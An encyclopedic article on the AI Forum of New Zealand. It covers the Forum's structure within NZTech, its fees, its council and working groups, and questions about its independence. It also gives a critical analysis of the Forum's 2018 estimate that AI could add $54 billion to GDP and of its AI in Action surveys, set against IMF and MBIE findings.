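# The AI Forum of New Zealand: its research, its Trustworthy AI principles and its part in national AI policy

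## What the AI Forum is, who belongs to it and who runs it

The AI Forum of New Zealand (AI Forum NZ, or in Māori Te Kāhui Atamai Iahiko o Aotearoa) is a not-for-profit association that promotes the use of artificial intelligence in New Zealand. Its members are companies, public agencies, universities and individuals, whose annual fees help fund it. Since 2017 the Forum has published research on what AI could do for the economy, surveyed organisations about their use of AI, written a set of principles for trustworthy AI and pressed the government for a national AI strategy.

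The Forum launched in Wellington on 7 June 2017. NZTech, the national technology industry association, described it at the time as a joint initiative with the government and leading AI companies. Its first chair was Stu Christie, an investment manager at the New Zealand Venture Investment Fund. Christie told Computerworld New Zealand that other countries were already building national strategies, and that the Forum would raise New Zealand's awareness of AI and skill in using it, and "identify strategic opportunities for economic growth". From the start, the Forum's stated aims included helping to steer government policy.

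### A community inside NZTech

The Forum calls itself a non-governmental organisation, but it is not a legal entity of its own. Under its *Charter Document* (2018), which NZTech's board adopted on 24 October 2018, the Forum is a "Community" of NZTech, has no separate corporate existence and acts through NZTech. The Forum's *Terms of Reference* (2024) for a working group on AI strategy repeated this in April 2024. NZTech is now called Tech New Zealand and says it has 16 such communities.

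This arrangement limits what the Forum can do by itself. NZTech employs the Forum's executive director. The Forum's elected board, the Executive Council, can set policy, write a strategic plan, create working groups and oversee the discretionary budget that NZTech allocates to it, but it cannot sign contracts, borrow, invest or hire anyone. NZTech's board can rewrite the Charter or dissolve the Forum at any time. Members who want to dissolve the Forum themselves, for instance to set up a separate body, need a three-quarters majority at a special meeting and then the approval of NZTech's board.

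The two governing documents differ slightly on how fees may be used. Under the Charter, Forum members' fees go solely to Forum purposes. Under NZTech's *Constitution of the New Zealand Technology Industry Association Incorporated* (2025), all fees go into accounts in NZTech's name and are "absolutely at the disposal of the Board", either for NZTech's own purposes or to meet the contractual obligations that came with the money. If the documents conflict, NZTech's rules prevail. This gives NZTech's Board final authority over the fees, but it is not evidence that NZTech has ever spent the Forum's fees on something else.

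The Forum has some influence over NZTech in return. Any community that brings in more than a fifth of NZTech's total fees qualifies for a seat on its board, although the community may have to wait for a vacancy. The Forum's current chair, Mahsa McCauley, sits on NZTech's board, according to Te Tini Tangaroa's *Dr Mahsa McCauley*.

### Members, fees and sponsors

The Forum had 43 member organisations in May 2018. *AI Forum Members Update May 2024* (AI Forum NZ, 2024) put the number at just over 185, the highest until then. Growth then quickened, with 242 members by November 2024 (AI Forum NZ, *Member's Update*, 2024) and 255 by June 2025 (AI Forum NZ, *Member's Update*, 2025). The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which publishes the national AI strategy, gave a figure of over 230 in 2025. By January 2026 the Forum's joining page advertised a community of 288, and in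 May 2026 the Forum gave "more than 280" in a public profile.

Three quarters of the members are businesses. Government agencies make up 8%, academic institutions 5%, and individuals and non-governmental organisations the remaining 12%. Just over half are in Auckland and a quarter in the Wellington region. Some of the Forum's other figures seem less up to date than its membership count. It said its members had "more than 110,000" employees in May 2024, November 2024 and June 2025, although membership grew by more than a third over that period. Either most of the new members were very small or the Forum had not updated the total.

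Fees depend on an organisation's size. All staff of a member organisation count as members. These were the rates on the joining page in January 2026, in New Zealand dollars before sales tax:

| Class | Annual revenue or type | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| Major corporate | Over $75 million | $17,500 |
| Large corporate | $50–75 million | $11,500 |
| Medium corporate, ministry, department or university | $20–50 million for companies | $9,000 |
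| Small corporate, small agency or polytechnic | $5–20 million for companies | $3,000 |
| Medium-sized small business | $1–5 million | $1,100 |
| Small business | Under $1 million | $850 |
| Start-up | New Zealand-owned, under three years old, under $1 million | $200 |
| Individual | Students and self-employed people, for example | $250 |

One major corporate therefore pays as much as 70 individuals. The January 2026 page bases the fee on global revenue, but another copy of the page bases it on New Zealand revenue. Using New Zealand revenue could put a multinational with a small local office several classes lower. Organisations can also buy a package from Tech New Zealand that covers several of its communities, with a capped price for corporates, government agencies and universities.

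Individual membership is open only to people who do not work for an organisation that could join. AI Forum NZ explains that this is because the benefits of taking part go to the participant's employer. A bank employee, for example, cannot join as an individual even if the bank is not a member.

Sponsors and partners add to the Forum's income from fees. In *Summit highlights*, Newman (2025) thanked sponsors of the Forum's summit and awards, and named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company, and the University of Waikato as partners in its annual hackathon. The consultancy Deloitte and the technology services company Datacom also supported the hackathon. AWS has also sponsored the Forum's surveys.

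### Chairs, directors and the Executive Council

Christie chaired the Forum until late 2019. Megan Tapsell, then one of the heads of technology at ANZ bank, took over, with the technology lawyer Louise Taylor as deputy, according to NZTech's *Trio of NZ business women leading AI in NZ*. Tapsell was chair in November 2024. By May 2026 the chair was McCauley, an associate professor of AI at Auckland University of Technology (AUT).

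Ben Reid was the first executive director. Emma Naji, a computer scientist who had founded a drone company in Britain, succeeded Reid in 2019 and later became a principal adviser at Statistics New Zealand. Madeline Newman has held the post since 2022. Newman previously spent 20 years in Britain working with AI and other technology in mental health, financial services and regulation, according to HRNZ's *Madeline Newman*.

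The members elect most of the Executive Council by category. The 2018 Charter provides for 15 seats:

- six for companies with revenue over $75 million;
- two for other corporates;
- two for small businesses and start-ups;
- two for government bodies;
- two for education;
- one for a person whom the council invites.

Each organisation has one vote, whatever it pays, and candidates must come from the category they want to represent. Terms last two years, and nobody may serve more than three in a row unless the members allow an exception. The council chooses its own chair every year. AI Forum NZ's *New Exec Council and a New Advisory Panel* reports that 19 candidates stood for seven places in November 2022. For the 2025 election, AI Forum NZ (2025) invited nominations for seven seats in the ordinary categories, four of them for major corporates, and for two new seats for the Forum's Māori advisory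 panel. Members voted online in October, and the results were due at the Annual Meeting on 12 November.

*AI and our Human world* (Newman, 2026) lists the council's members as of 12 May 2026. Six work for large companies: Shivonne Londt (AWS), Colby Raley (Microsoft), Buzzy Busby (Google), Nilay Rathod (the telecommunications company Spark), Amy Dove (Deloitte) and Liam Gilbey (Air New Zealand). Emma MacDonald of Stats NZ and Jess Robertson of Earth Sciences NZ come from public bodies. McCauley and Albert Bifet of the University of Waikato hold academic posts. Maria Mingallon of the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald is deputy chair. Ming Cheuk (ElementX), Emily Reeve (Datagrid) and Brandon Hutcheson (HSO Group) also come from business.

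The last two council members are Riki Hollings and Maureen Crampton, both from the Māori panel, whom Newman listed by iwi (tribe) instead of employer. Hollings leads Spark's Māori strategy, according to AI Forum NZ's *Kāhui Māori Atamai Iahiko*, so Spark has two of its people on the council. NZTech's chief executive, Graeme Muller, is also on the list.

Council members must attend monthly meetings, take part in working groups and help keep the Forum solvent by "promoting membership growth". The last duty gives them all a reason to keep large fee-payers happy.

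### Working groups, the Māori panel and the summit

About 200 volunteers, by the Forum's own count, do most of its work. The Executive Council creates working groups and sets their goals. There were seven in June 2025, covering AI governance, generative AI, the environment, human resources, construction and engineering, a national "AI Blueprint", and Māori interests. By May 2026 Newman counted nine, with education and a Pacific advisory forum among the additions.

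The governance group launched a free website of toolkits and frameworks in November 2023 with support from Callaghan Innovation, a government innovation agency, and refreshed it in October 2025. The environment group published a report with the Ministry for the Environment and Stats NZ in 2022. It also runs the hackathon, which grew from over 200 participants in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025. In December 2023 the generative AI group showed a prototype of a "living" white paper, a document that AI assembles to suit each reader, and planned a public release for late 2024 or early 2025. The paper had still not been released in June 2025, but in May 2026 Newman listed it as available.

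Kāhui Māori Atamai Iahiko, the Māori advisory panel, dates from November 2022. Karaitiana Taiuru, a specialist in Māori data and intellectual property, chairs it. Its task is to bring te ao Māori, the Māori world view, into the Forum's work and to examine how AI affects Māori. The panel held its first public event in September 2024, on what large language models could mean for Māori language, data and culture. It only advised until June 2025, when two of its members joined the Executive Council. That year's election gave the panel its own seats, which raised its standing, though two votes cannot carry a decision. The panel's web page quotes a warning from the spoken-word poet Arihia Hall at the Forum's 2022 summit that "tangata whenua fears are often the first to be silenced". Tangata whenua, the people of the land, are Māori.

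The Aotearoa AI Summit is the Forum's main public event. More than 400 people attended the fourth summit, in Auckland in September 2025, where the minister Shane Reti announced up to $70 million over seven years for AI research. The Forum scheduled the fifth for 8 and 9 September 2026. The summit brings together ministers and people who sell or buy AI, and it gives the Forum something to offer sponsors.

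The Forum has belonged to the Partnership on AI, an international body in which technology companies, universities and civil society groups work out good practice, but it is unclear whether it still does. In November 2025 the Forum claimed membership on its "who we are" page, but on the same page it still described the Māori panel as being set up, three years after the panel had formed. The Partnership's own entry, *AI Forum New Zealand*, comes from an old version of its website. In May 2026 Newman cited the Forum's contributions to the International AI Safety Report and to international AI standards, and did not mention the Partnership.

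### The question of independence

The Forum presents itself as a "trusted partner" of industry and government, with an evidence-based approach, and describes its surveys as independent. It also exists to promote AI. Its primary object under the Charter is to advance awareness, understanding and capability in AI "for the benefit of all Kiwis". Its secondary objects are those of NZTech, which include maintaining a positive image for the technology industry and promoting a "positive regulatory framework" for it. These aims are normal for a trade association but awkward for a body that also advises the public and the government on how far to trust AI.

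The Forum has visible ties to companies that sell AI services. AWS, Microsoft and Google all have people on its council. Raley of Microsoft chaired the working group on AI governance in 2024 and 2025, and the group's website was relaunched at Microsoft's Wellington office. A local company used Google technology to build the pilot of the living white paper. In October 2025 the Forum published an item on its news page introducing AWS's partner firms to potential customers. The day before, it had published an article on how ElementX, Cheuk's company, applies the Forum's AI Principles. None of this proves that a vendor has changed a finding or a recommendation, but the Charter offers little protection against it. The Charter mentions conflicts of interest only as a ground for disciplining members whose activities may conflict with the objects of the Forum or of NZTech.

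The Forum bases its case on the breadth of its membership. It wants to bring together developers, users, investors, regulators, researchers and the interested public, and in a small country that group would have few members without the companies that supply most of the technology. No company can outvote the others, and public servants, academics and Māori representatives sit on the council. The Forum also supports some regulation. Newman argued in May 2026 that guardrails and proportionate regulation build public confidence, and described New Zealand as a country of high AI use and low trust. In this argument, regulation is valuable largely because it lets innovation "move further and faster".

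The Charter reserves six seats for the largest companies and none for consumers, trade unions or civil society groups. The presence of public agencies also brings the Forum close to the government it lobbies. When the Government Chief Digital Officer appointed an expert panel to guide the public service's use of AI, the panel's chair, Michael Witbrock, was on the Forum's council. Another panel member, Frith Tweedie, was on the council in November 2024. The Forum now lists "direct engagement" with the $70 million research fund among the benefits of joining. It is an industry association with a broad membership, and its claims about the value of AI need the same checking as any other trade body's.

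## The 2018 report: what it estimated and recommended

In *Shaping a Future New Zealand* (2018), the AI Forum of New Zealand estimated that AI could add up to $54 billion to the country's annual gross domestic product (GDP) by 2035. The Forum also argued that AI will not cause mass unemployment and called for a national AI strategy. Clare Curran, then the minister for government digital services, launched the report on 2 May 2018.

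### Who made it and who paid

Ben Reid, the Forum's executive director, compiled the report from the work of two research firms. The market research company IDC did the interviews and surveys. Sapere, an economic consultancy, reviewed 58 papers on the economics of AI and built the model behind the $54 billion estimate. Hayden Glass of Sapere and the independent economist Aaron Schiff did the economic analysis. MBIE gave what its chief executive, Carolyn Tremain, called "foundational support". The other main supporters were NZTech, ANZ bank, Auckland's economic development agency ATEED, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

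Some of these supporters stood to gain from the report's message, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, which sell AI. Microsoft and ANZ each contributed a foreword, and the case studies include ANZ's voice recognition, a skin cancer project with IBM, and a freight company's forecasting system that runs on Microsoft software. MBIE, which helped to fund the research, also peer-reviewed the economics. However, Sapere published its assumptions for each industry, so anyone can rework the estimate.

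### A survey of firms already interested in AI

IDC interviewed 46 people active in AI in universities, technology companies, consultancies and organisations that used the technology. It also drew on two surveys. One was a 20-question online questionnaire, sent out through NZTech, IDC and MBIE and aimed at firms that were using or considering AI. Its respondents came mostly from technically advanced sectors such as telecommunications, media, professional services and finance. The other was a regional survey from June 2017, whose 50 New Zealand respondents all came from companies with at least 100 employees. IDC excluded anyone who did not intend to adopt AI.

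The AI Forum of New Zealand did not state how many people answered the online questionnaire. It described the respondents as "primarily large enterprises" in the main text, but according to the appendix, 30% had fewer than 20 staff. The description in the main text may fit the regional survey better.

Two results became headlines. Of the respondents, 52% thought that AI was or would be a "game changer" in their organisation, and 36% said that their board was discussing it. A sample of firms with an interest in AI will contain more enthusiasts than the economy does, so the 52% is a poor guide to business in general, and the share of boards discussing AI was probably lower than 36% at other firms. Within the sample, boards were discussing AI at 58% of organisations that had deployed it and 28% of those still considering it.

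The Forum warned that its adoption figure of just over 20% might not represent the whole economy. It was less careful when it wrote that "most New Zealanders are ambivalent about AI", since its surveys covered organisations, not the public.

### How AI adds $54 billion

Sapere estimated that New Zealand's economy would produce $22.5 billion to $53.6 billion more in 2035 with AI than without it, in 2015 dollars. The estimate covers only the gains from AI taking over some of the work that people do and those people moving to other work. Any gains from new products would be additional.

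Sapere adapted a model by the economist Robin Hanson. His 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* treats the economy as a range of jobs, each of which a person or a computer can fill. In the model, computers start with the jobs where people have the smallest advantage and take on more as computing gets cheaper. They act as extra workers, whose number can grow much faster than the human population.

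For each of 18 industries, Sapere calculated a steady rate of growth:

g = [gA + p(1 − b)gH − p·b·gP] / (1 − β − p·b)

- g is the annual growth of the industry's output.
- gA is the growth of general technology.
- gH is the growth of human labour.
- gP is the annual change in the cost of the computers that deliver AI, which is negative when costs fall.
- p is the importance of labour in production.
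- β is the importance of all capital other than AI.
- b is the share of the industry's work that AI can do.

Without AI, b is zero. As b rises, part of labour's contribution shifts from people, whose numbers change slowly, to computers, which get cheaper every year. The denominator also shrinks, because a growing industry can afford more computers, which make it grow faster still. Hanson's full equation has two more terms for the period when jobs are passing from people to machines. These terms drop out when b is constant, as in Sapere's steady state.

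For manufacturing, Sapere put p at 0.40 and β at 0.35. Technology improves by 0.74% a year, human labour shrinks by 0.54% and computing costs fall by 20%. With no AI, growth is (0.74 − 0.40 × 0.54) / 0.65, or about 0.8% a year. This matches the industry's growth from 1991 to 2015 because Sapere set the technology figure to produce that match. In the high scenario, AI can do 12.6% of the work, which raises the top of the fraction to 1.56, lowers the bottom to 0.60 and increases growth to 2.6% a year.

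Nearly all of that increase depends on the price of computing, which Sapere assumed would fall by 20% a year for every industry. If it fell by 10% a year instead, the gain from AI would drop from 1.8 percentage points to just under 1.

The result is just as sensitive to b. Sapere started from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely computers are to take over each occupation, and matched them to New Zealand census data. It then multiplied the result by an estimate of the share of firms in each industry that would reorganise themselves to innovate over five years, which ranged from 27% to 88%, and again by its own view of realistic uptake, which was 0.2 in the low scenario and 0.4 in the high one.

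Those last two factors account for the whole difference between $22.5 billion and $53.6 billion, so the range doesn't reflect uncertainty about computing costs or what happens to displaced workers. Without the 0.4, AI could do 31.5% of manufacturing work, and the equation would predict growth of almost 6% a year for the industry. For the same reason, Sapere also scaled down the returns to labour and capital so that growth rates would not become "unrealistically large".

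Sapere assumed that AI adoption would follow an S-shaped curve, starting at zero in 2015 and reaching 50% of its potential in 2025, 95.5% in 2030 and 100% in 2035. Each industry's growth rate moves along this curve from its level without AI to its level with AI. AI would raise manufacturing output in 2035 by about 9% in the low scenario and 20% in the high one. That is a gain of $2.6 billion to $6.3 billion, according to Figure.NZ's *Estimated economic impact of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, which carries Sapere's data. Finance, manufacturing, construction and professional services account for 44% of the total gain in the high scenario. Agriculture, forestry and fishing would gain at most $1.2 billion, because they employ relatively few people and use relatively little technology.

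Sapere described its estimates as the "size of the prize", not as projections. It gave no figures for the years before 2035 because the adoption curve was only an approximation. Figure.NZ likewise warns that the numbers "should not be interpreted as forecasts". The Forum's highlights page gave the $54 billion but not the lower figure. In press coverage, Putt (2018), in *New Zealand unprepared for AI*, and New Zealand Law Society's *Report looks at New Zealand AI landscape* also gave only the top of the national range, though both passed on the caveats about the survey.

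The estimate also leaves out most of the cost of adopting AI. Sapere's equation includes the price of computers, but not retraining, new processes or failed projects. *The Potential Economic Impacts of AI* (2018), the AI Forum of New Zealand's companion literature review, notes that none of the studies it covered had modelled the cost of bringing AI into the workplace either. The two documents also give different sources and years for a figure of US$15.7 trillion for AI's contribution to the world economy. The review credits it to PwC, for 2030, and the main report to Accenture, for 2035.

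### Will AI cause mass unemployment?

Sapere assumed that displaced workers would move to equally productive tasks in the same industry, and called this a "crucial assumption". Because this assumption rules out mass unemployment, the $54 billion figure cannot be used as evidence that AI will not cause it.

The Forum's evidence for the claim is historical. Mobile phones, household broadband and business computing each took about 13 years to become widespread in New Zealand. Manufacturers that bought electric motors needed another 30 years to redesign their factories around them. The Forum therefore expected AI to take 20 to 40 years to have its full effect on employment. Sapere's adoption curve finishes in 20 years, the short end of that range. The labour market had also absorbed large changes before. New Zealand had 21,000 typists and stenographers in 1966 and has almost none now, and farming,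 forestry and fishing have fallen from nearly 40% of jobs to about 7%.

The Forum estimated that, in the worst case, AI would remove one million jobs over 40 years, while normal turnover would remove more than ten million. The turnover figure is a conservative estimate, since official figures in the report show about half a million jobs ending each year between 2013 and 2016, or 20 million over 40 years at that rate.

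But net job growth is a better yardstick than turnover, which includes seasonal and temporary jobs and many jobs that soon reappear with another employer. Fruit-picking jobs, for example, return each year, unlike typists' jobs, which did not come back. On the same official figures, New Zealand gained about 52,000 jobs a year from 2013 to 2016. Losing a million jobs over 40 years would mean losing 25,000 a year, or about half of that growth. Over 20 years it would mean losing 50,000 a year, or nearly all of it. Mass unemployment would not necessarily follow, since AI would also create work, but the change is much larger than "a tenth of normal turnover" suggests.

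The Forum was also inconsistent about Frey and Osborne. In the chapter on jobs, it complained that large job-loss estimates lack context and provide "sensational content for the media". It attributed one such estimate, that 46% of New Zealand jobs would cease to exist, to the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research (NZIER). But according to the Forum's own literature review, NZIER had applied Frey and Osborne's method and found that 46% of workers faced a high risk of automation, which is a weaker claim.

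The review also explains why many economists think Frey and Osborne's numbers are too high. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, although most jobs mix tasks that computers can and cannot do. They thought computers could do 98% of bookkeeping and auditing clerks' jobs, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of people in those roles could do their work without dealing with others. Arntz and colleagues put the share of all jobs at high risk of automation at 9% across 21 OECD countries, against Frey and Osborne's 47% for the United States. Sapere nevertheless based b on Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Its heavy discounts make this easier to defend, but the Forum still estimated GDP using numbers it thought too alarming as a guide to jobs.

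Hanson's paper is less reassuring than the Forum's use of it suggests. Hanson found that wages rise while computers do few jobs, but can fall as fast as computer prices once computers do most jobs. Sapere's high estimates of b run from 5.7% to 16%, so its model never gets near the point where wages fall. Hanson did not consider new kinds of jobs, which could soften that fall.

The Forum also limited the report to narrow AI, meaning systems that perform one specific task, and cited a prediction that these would account for 99.5% of AI spending over the following decade. It expected people to have a lasting advantage in creativity, initiative and leadership.

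### The IMF's 2026 analysis

Tavares (2026) also examined both questions for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in *AI and New Zealand's Productivity Challenge*. Tavares scored each occupation in the 2023 census on its exposure, meaning how much AI overlaps with the abilities it requires, and on how likely AI is to help workers instead of replacing them. About 60% of New Zealand workers are in highly exposed occupations, made up of 33% whom AI is more likely to help and 27% at greater risk of displacement. Elsewhere Tavares puts the second group at about a third, but the breakdown by sex, 35.8% of women and 21.2% of men, fits 27% better.

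Most studies in the Forum's 2018 literature review found that low-skilled workers were at greatest risk. NZIER put 75% of labouring jobs at high risk but only 12% of jobs in professional services, and found more men than women in the affected industries. In Tavares's later results, by contrast, exposure rises with income and manual jobs are among the least exposed. The risk of displacement falls more on women and on people in the middle of the income range, many of them in clerical jobs.

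Tavares also modelled three scenarios for growth:

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Extra output after about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps skilled workers, but investment is hard to finance | 0.1 points | 6% |
| The same, with enough capital for investment | 0.13 points | 10% |
| The same, and AI makes all workers more productive | 0.4 points | 15% |

Output grows by more than productivity because AI raises the return on capital, which attracts investment. The gains are of the same order as those Sapere estimated for manufacturing, but take half as long. Their size depends partly on whether New Zealand firms can raise capital, which Sapere did not model. But the largest increase in productivity growth, from 0.13 to 0.4 points, comes from assuming that AI makes all workers more productive.

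The IMF's model also assumes full employment, so it cannot settle the argument about unemployment. In the model, workers who lose tasks to AI earn lower wages but stay in work. The model treats New Zealand as a closed economy and leaves out the disruption of the transition. Tavares calls the scenarios illustrations, not forecasts.

The two bodies disagree more clearly about policy. The Forum saw "no obvious reason" why existing labour market support would be inadequate, though it wanted the government to discuss what evidence should prompt it to reconsider. Tavares recommends retraining, active help for people changing jobs, and adequate social protection. The Forum also expected AI to spread over 10 to 15 years, which now looks less likely. Tavares cites an estimate, based on Microsoft data, that around 40% of working-age New Zealanders were using AI tools in 2025, although using a chatbot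 is much easier than reorganising a company.

### What the Forum recommended

The report has 14 recommendations under six themes:

- Strategy: a coordinated national AI strategy, and a larger place for AI in cybersecurity policy.
- Awareness: wider public discussion of AI and more research on its effects.
- Adoption: practical guides, training for company directors and small firms, and support for start-ups and exporters.
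- Data: more open government data, local datasets for training AI, and "data trusts" through which public and private bodies could share data safely.
- Talent: more university courses and researchers, easier immigration for specialists, AI lessons in schools, and a more diverse range of students.
- Law, ethics and society: an ethics working group, a review of employment practices, and reviews of the law on autonomous weapons, accident compensation and copyright.

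The Forum attached no budget or deadline to any of these recommendations. It did propose roles for itself, as the "centre of gravity" for public discussion, the facilitator of groups writing the practical guides and the home of the ethics working group. The proposed copyright review suited its sponsors particularly well, since it was to consider exceptions for text and data mining, which would help companies that train AI on other people's work. The recommendation on employment is somewhat at odds with the chapter on jobs, since it repeats OECD advice to consider unemployment insurance and longer notice periods.

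At the launch, Curran called for an action plan and an ethical framework, Putt reported. The minister did not promise a national strategy.

### The 2019 sequel

By September 2019 New Zealand still had no AI strategy, and the Forum changed its advice. Its report *Towards our intelligent future* (2019) urged the country not to wait for one. It proposed starting from the government's existing goals and looking for places where AI could help. MBIE, ANZ, Google and Microsoft supported the research again, joined by the insurer IAG and the telecommunications company Spark.

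The Forum chose three examples: reducing deaths from breast cancer, reducing deaths on the roads, and controlling wilding pines, which are conifers that spread as weeds across open country. For the pines, it imagined a national computer model that would find young trees in satellite and aerial photographs, and drones and robots that would then remove them. It compared this with the $27 million a year then spent on controlling the trees. The plan was an untested idea and would have needed new rules for free-flying drones. For breast cancer screening, a product was already in use. Software from the Wellington company Volpara, which measures the density of breast tissue to show who may need further scans, covered 7.1% of the American screening market. The Forum has also published separate reports on AI in health, the environment and government.

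*Time for urgency*, the Forum's press release for the sequel, put the economic gain at between 5.6% and 10.4% of GDP by 2030. This new estimate used models from McKinsey and PwC instead of Sapere's.

The Forum also described the sequel as the first examination of Māori attitudes to AI. The 2018 report had given the subject a single page. It recognised that data is as important as knowledge in Māori culture, but also relayed a view from its interviews that AI raised "no real cultural considerations" for iwi, because they operate like any other business. In 2019 the Forum argued instead that te ao Māori should shape how people develop and use AI, and that the country's data could be a taonga, or treasure. It wanted a better understanding of Māori approaches to data sovereignty, wellbeing and business, and acknowledged that very few Māori worked in AI.

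## The AI in Action surveys of New Zealand organisations

In 2024 the Forum began a repeated survey of AI use in New Zealand organisations. It has published three reports, all titled *AI in Action*, in September 2024, March 2025 and August 2025. The August 2025 report appears to be the latest, although the Forum first planned to run the survey every quarter and then every six months.

In each round, more than 90% of AI users said that AI had made their workers more efficient. But the respondents were volunteers, and a much larger official survey in 2026 found lower AI use and smaller gains.

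### How the survey works

Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington, led the research with an assistant, Hayden Andersen. Their online questionnaire has two parts. In Part 1, respondents give their organisation's industry and number of staff, and say whether it uses AI. Non-users say whether they plan to start, and the questionnaire ends there for them. Users select the types of AI they have and the business functions they use it in, such as marketing or finance.

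For each function, they then answer five questions:

- what share of staff use AI;
- whether it cost anything to set up;
- whether it has a running cost;
- whether it has had a financial effect on output;
- whether it has saved operating costs.

They give amounts in dollar ranges that Stats NZ suggested. Part 1 ends with four questions about staff: whether AI has replaced any, made them more efficient, reduced hiring or created career opportunities. Part 2 is optional and collects case studies.

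The efficiency result is based on respondents' own yes-or-no judgements, and the survey doesn't measure output. The Forum nevertheless described the 2024 answers as "measurable efficiency gains" when it later advertised the third round.

AWS sponsored all three rounds, and one of its employees, Tim Bradley, represented the Forum's Executive Council on the project each time. The university's record of the first report, Lensen, Andersen and colleagues' *AI in Action* (2024), lists NZTech as the funder of the survey, analysis and report. The March 2025 round had more sponsors, including the AI companies Maximon, Kōwhai AI and Fraxional AI, which were also the subjects of three of that report's six case studies. The university team analysed the survey data, but the case studies are largely companies' own accounts of their success. One in the August report says that a training provider cut the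 time it takes to create a course "by 80%", from six weeks to six minutes, which would be a cut of more than 99%.

The Forum does not explain in its reports how it found respondents. The best evidence is a public notice for the third round, AI Forum New Zealand's *Who should I believe when it comes to AI?*, in which Newman invited "New Zealanders to share their experiences". People who already use AI are more likely to notice and accept such an invitation. The Forum reports no random sampling and no weighting to make the answers representative of the economy. Respondents named their organisation only in Part 2, so the researchers could not use names to identify two people answering for the same organisation.

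### The results

| | September 2024 | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 232 | 200 | 166 |
| Use AI | 67% | 82% | Not published |
| *Of those using AI:* | | | |
| Workers are more efficient | 96% | 93% | 91% |
| AI has replaced workers | 8% | 7% | 14% |
| Less need to hire | 29% | 40% | 45% |
| New career opportunities | 49% | 62% | 55% |
| Positive financial effect on output | 50% | 56% | 50% |
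| Savings on operating costs | 62% | 71% | 77% |
| Largest industry among respondents | Education, 22% | Professional services, 33% | Professional services, 43% |

The report has a chart of AI use by industry but no overall figure, so it doesn't confirm the 93% that some accounts give for AI use in August 2025.

Most of these percentages come from far fewer people than the top row suggests. In 2024 the researchers received 276 responses and counted 232 as valid, 155 from AI users and 77 from non-users. Of the non-users, 43 planned to start using AI. Only 93 of the users finished Part 1, and 16 began Part 2. The staff questions come at the end of Part 1, so the 96% who reported greater efficiency are out of about 93 people. The 8% who said AI had replaced workers represent about seven organisations.

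The survey asked about each function in which an organisation used AI, so the heaviest users had the most questions to answer. Someone whose organisation used AI in six functions faced 30 questions about them before reaching the ones on staff. The researchers acknowledged in 2024 that this had "deterred many participants from completing the survey" and promised to revise it. In March 2025 they added two more questions for each function, although one of these asked whether the respondent could answer for that function. The Forum did not publish how many people completed the survey in either 2025 round.

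One of the 2024 headline figures is also wrong. The Forum reported that 55% of AI users had generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. But respondents could choose several types of AI, and 55% is generative AI's share of all 267 choices. Of the 155 users, 147 chose generative AI, so the correct figure is about 95%.

### Did AI use really rise?

The Forum announced the second round under the title *AI Adoption Surges Across New Zealand*. The increase from 67% to 82% is unlikely to be due to chance, even with samples this small. But the mix of respondents also changed between the two rounds. Professional services firms made up 11% of responses in September 2024, 33% in March 2025 and 43% that August. Education fell from 22% to 14%, and is missing from the August table of industries. In the March results, AI use was lower in education than in professional services, so a shift in responses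 from education to professional services would raise the total even if no organisation had changed what it did.

The researchers acknowledged this problem in March, when they wrote that a fall in expensive AI projects might be due to "the different demographic responses in this survey round". They hoped that later rounds would help to separate such shifts from real change. The Forum could have started to separate the two by recalculating each round with the same mix of industries, but it published no such comparison.

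The increase in reported job losses, from 7% to 14%, is even less certain. If about 100 people answered the question in each round, the increase would be only seven organisations. Even with random samples, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

AI Forum New Zealand treated the increase as real and explained it with the heading "Increased job losses reflect recession", but gave no data showing that recession was the cause. The survey records whether AI has replaced workers, not why an employer cut jobs. The Forum cites a 6.4% fall in GDP per person since late 2022, but on that measure the economy was already weak when the first two rounds found 7% to 8%. It also says that many businesses kept their savings instead of adding staff, which could explain fewer hires but not the replacement of existing workers. A recession may have played some part, since firms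 under pressure have more reason to use AI to cut jobs, but a change in respondents is at least as plausible an explanation.

The answers on hiring are probably a better indication of AI's effect on work. The share reporting less need to hire rose in both later rounds, though the change in respondents affects this figure too. Lensen warned in 2024 that employers might not answer truthfully about replacing workers, because they could face a public backlash. He expected some of the effect to be a "sinking lid", where an organisation hires fewer people and shrinks without dismissing anyone.

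### Costs and savings

The August 2025 report gives inconsistent figures for set-up costs. In its summary, 75% of organisations spent under $5,000 and 58% spent under $1,000, but in the main text these figures are 70% and 44%. The share that had spent over $50,000 a year earlier is nearly 30% in the summary and nearly 20% in the main text. Both versions show costs falling, but the size of the fall is unclear. A fall makes sense because 74% of users now relied entirely on ready-made tools.

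Newman's foreword to the March report also swapped the efficiency figures for the first two rounds and described the 96% as a share of "New Zealand workers", though the survey had asked about organisations. The August summary says that more than a quarter of respondents gained over $50,000 a year, but the main text gives this as a quarter of those willing to put a figure on their savings, and 23% were unwilling.

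The Forum also drew too strong a conclusion from the link between spending and benefits. In 2024 the researchers compared costs with financial gains using Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. They found correlations of 0.68 to 0.78, and the Forum concluded that the benefits of AI "often outweigh these costs". A correlation cannot show whether benefits exceed costs, because it would be perfect even if every organisation got back only half of what it spent. Large organisations also tend to both spend and save more than small ones, which may explain part of the correlation. In March 2025 the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.42, and the researchers concluded that returns depended more on the particular business.

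### The official survey of 2026

The government now has its own figures from MBIE's *Survey of Business Operations 2026* (2026), which drew its sample from the 46,480 New Zealand businesses with six or more employees. The research company Ipsos invited 19,985 of them in June and July 2026, and 9,904 replied. Answering was compulsory, and MBIE warned that organisations could be fined up to $12,000 for refusing. About half still did not reply, which may have introduced some bias, but Stats NZ chose the sample and the results are weighted.

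The survey found that 52% of businesses were using AI and another 18% planned to (Xinhua, *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI*, 2026). Among users, almost 60% said AI had increased worker productivity, and nearly 90% reported no change in overall employment. The most common benefit, reported by 68% of users, was faster access to accurate information for making decisions (Hines, *AI productivity gains reshape workforce planning for NZ businesses*, 2026).

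These figures imply that about three in ten of all businesses saw a productivity gain from AI. The equivalent figure from the Forum's March 2025 round would be about three quarters, even though it was more than a year earlier, when fewer businesses probably used AI.

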